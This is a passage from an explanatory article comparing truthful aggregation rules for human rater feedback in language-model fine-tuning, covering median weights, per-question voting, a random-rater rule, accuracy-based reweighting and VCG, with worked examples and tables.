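where C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the rater with the worst coverage. The first term comes from using medians instead of averages, and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant while doubling the raters, developers would need about four times as many labels from each one, or eight times as many in total.

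The first term relies on the median weight approaching the average as more raters join, which happens if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in general. If two-thirds of a large population had a weight of -$1 on caution and the rest had $6, the average would be $1.33, but the median would stay at -$1 however many raters the developers hired. The guarantee fails when a minority cares much more than the majority, which is also when charges would help most.

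### A vote on every question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in a different way, by dividing the choice of a policy into many choices between two answers.

Like VCG, a truthful rule without payments gives each rater her favourite item from a menu that she can't enlarge. Without prices, most menus have to be short, because the same policy must be every rater's favourite from her own menu. In a majority vote between two answers, for example, a rater can choose either answer if the others are tied, but otherwise her menu has only one item.

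The paper's voting rule covers the questions that people will ask the finished model, each with two possible answers. For each question, the developers use a rater's weights to work out which answer she would prefer, and count that as her vote. They may decide by simple majority or by any other rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely to win and a unanimous choice always wins. A rater's total value is a sum over all the questions, and each vote affects only one of them. She therefore does best if every vote matches her real preference, and she can't add weight to a vote by exaggerating.

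The proof assumes that raters report their weights directly. If the developers estimated the weights from labels instead, some votes on close questions would be wrong, and raters could again gain a little by exaggerating to prevent this. The developers also have to know roughly what users will ask.

Ordinary RLHF is close to copying a label from a randomly chosen rater for each question. If raters see the same mix of questions as users, the two methods are worth the same to each person. Raters can still gain by exaggerating how decisive they are, but developers could prevent this by telling all raters to always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly.

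### One model in place of a random rater

One of these truthful rules picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer she prefers. Implementing this directly would require a separate model for each rater, but the paper shows that a single model can give every rater the same expected value as the random rule.

Let x_z be the difference in features between the two answers to question z, and p_z the probability that the model gives the first one. The model's impact ψ and its value to rater i are

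$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[x_z\,(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\big], \qquad U_i = \langle \theta_i, \psi \rangle$$

where θᵢ is her set of weights, and her value is measured relative to a model that picks answers at random. Two models with the same impact are worth the same to everyone, even if they answer individual questions differently.

Suppose users ask two questions equally often, and the two possible answers differ by one unit of caution on the first question and two units on the second. Two of three raters like caution and the third dislikes it, so a randomly chosen rater picks the cautious answer 67 per cent of the time on both questions. A single model with a weight of 0.42 on caution gives the cautious answer 60 per cent of the time on the first question and 70 per cent on the second. The average amount of caution is the same under both methods, so each rater is as well off with the model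 as with a randomly chosen rater.

If the raters are unanimous on too many questions, a single model may only come close to the right impact, because a Bradley-Terry model never assigns any answer a probability of 1.

The researchers calculated how much value the random-rater rule would lose compared with the best possible policy on four sets of real choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people preferring each answer, so a margin of 0.66 means an average split of 83 to 17.

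| Subject | Value lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The rule loses less when people agree more. A majority vote on each question is also truthful, and it would probably lose less in many of these cases because it wouldn't give the unpopular answer 17 per cent of the time, as the rule does. The researchers didn't test it.

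The worst-case loss has no limit. Suppose one rater in a group of ten would gain $100 from answer A, and the other nine would each gain one cent from answer B. The random-rater rule selects A only 10 per cent of the time, which is worse for the group than flipping a coin, and a majority vote would never select it.

The paper also describes a limit on influence that resembles a VCG charge without the money. For each rater, developers calculate what a policy is worth to everyone else, and reject it if it leaves them worse off than a reference model would by more than a set amount. The paper doesn't prove that this rule gives raters an incentive to report truthfully, and a rater might well gain by misreporting, since her report helps set the limits on everyone else.

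This limit and VCG both require developers to measure how one rater affects the others, and the paper's data suggest this is difficult. The researchers split each person's comparisons into two random halves and used each half to estimate every rater's effect on every other rater. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, with about 480 comparisons per person, 0.39 for language-model answers, with 57 per person, and only 0.08 for trolley problems, with 69. VCG charges based on so few labels would probably be very noisy too.

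### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust each rater's influence over time. In every round, raters report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developers train on a weighted average of these reports. They then release the model and learn from users' experience which answer was really preferred. They multiply each rater's weight by

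$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{her average squared error})$$

where α is a small number that depends on how many raters and rounds there are.

A rater who believes that users will prefer an answer with probability 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If her errors match these expectations in every round, she ends with about three times as much weight by reporting 0.7 as she would by reporting 1.

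Hao and Duan prove that honesty is the best strategy for raters who want the highest total weight over all rounds. They call this a desire for influence, which is different from wanting a particular policy. A rater who wants the model to favour one company could report honestly about cooking and history to build weight, then use that weight to promote the company. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the final policy, an assumption they consider more realistic.

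This difference also explains why Hao and Duan find that using the median does not make raters report truthfully. In their setting, each rater wants the developers to use his or her report, so each tries to guess the median, and in equilibrium they all report the same arbitrary number.

Over T rounds, the scheme's total extra error relative to always following the most accurate rater grows no faster than √T, so the average extra error per round approaches zero. In a simulation with randomly generated preferences, this average shrank over time, but it did not when reports were combined by averaging them or taking their median. The method requires a right answer to check reports against. It therefore suits raters who predict what users want, but it would gradually remove the influence of an honest rater who reported her own unusual taste.

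### Groups and the comparison with VCG

Votes and medians limit how much a colluding group can influence the result. Under VCG, two raters may be able to exaggerate their stakes together and pay nothing, but in a vote, 20 raters out of 1,000 never have more than 2 per cent of the votes, whatever stakes they claim. A rater can still gain influence by opening extra accounts, because each one adds a free vote.

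Raters can also trade votes. Suppose rater 1 would gain $5 from caution and lose $1 from brevity, rater 2 would gain $5 from brevity and lose $1 from caution, and rater 3 would lose $6 from either. If everyone is honest, both features fail under the median rule. If raters 1 and 2 each pretend to like both, the developers adopt both, so raters 1 and 2 gain $4 each and rater 3 loses $12. The same trade also benefits raters 1 and 2 under the random-rater rule. Like collusion under VCG, such a trade is fragile unless someone can enforce it.

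| Method | What raters report | Guarantee | Loss of total value | Money needed | Weakness to groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Values in money, stated or estimated from labels | Honesty is best whatever others do, up to estimation error | None if values are exact and everyone is honest | Charges, and wages to cover them | Members can exaggerate together and may pay nothing |
| Pessimistic median | Labels, which developers turn into weights | Honesty is nearly best if features can vary independently | Small if weights are symmetric, possibly large otherwise | No charges | Members can trade votes on features |
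| Vote on each question | Weights, which developers turn into votes | Honesty is best if reports are exact | No limit if a minority cares far more | No charges | Members can trade votes on questions |
| Random rater | Weights, as above | Honesty is best if reports are exact | 16 to 42% on four datasets, with no limit in the worst case | No charges | Members can trade votes on questions |
| Reweighting over time | Probabilities that users prefer an answer | Honesty is best for raters who want weight | Not measured, since the aim is accuracy | No charges | Not analysed |
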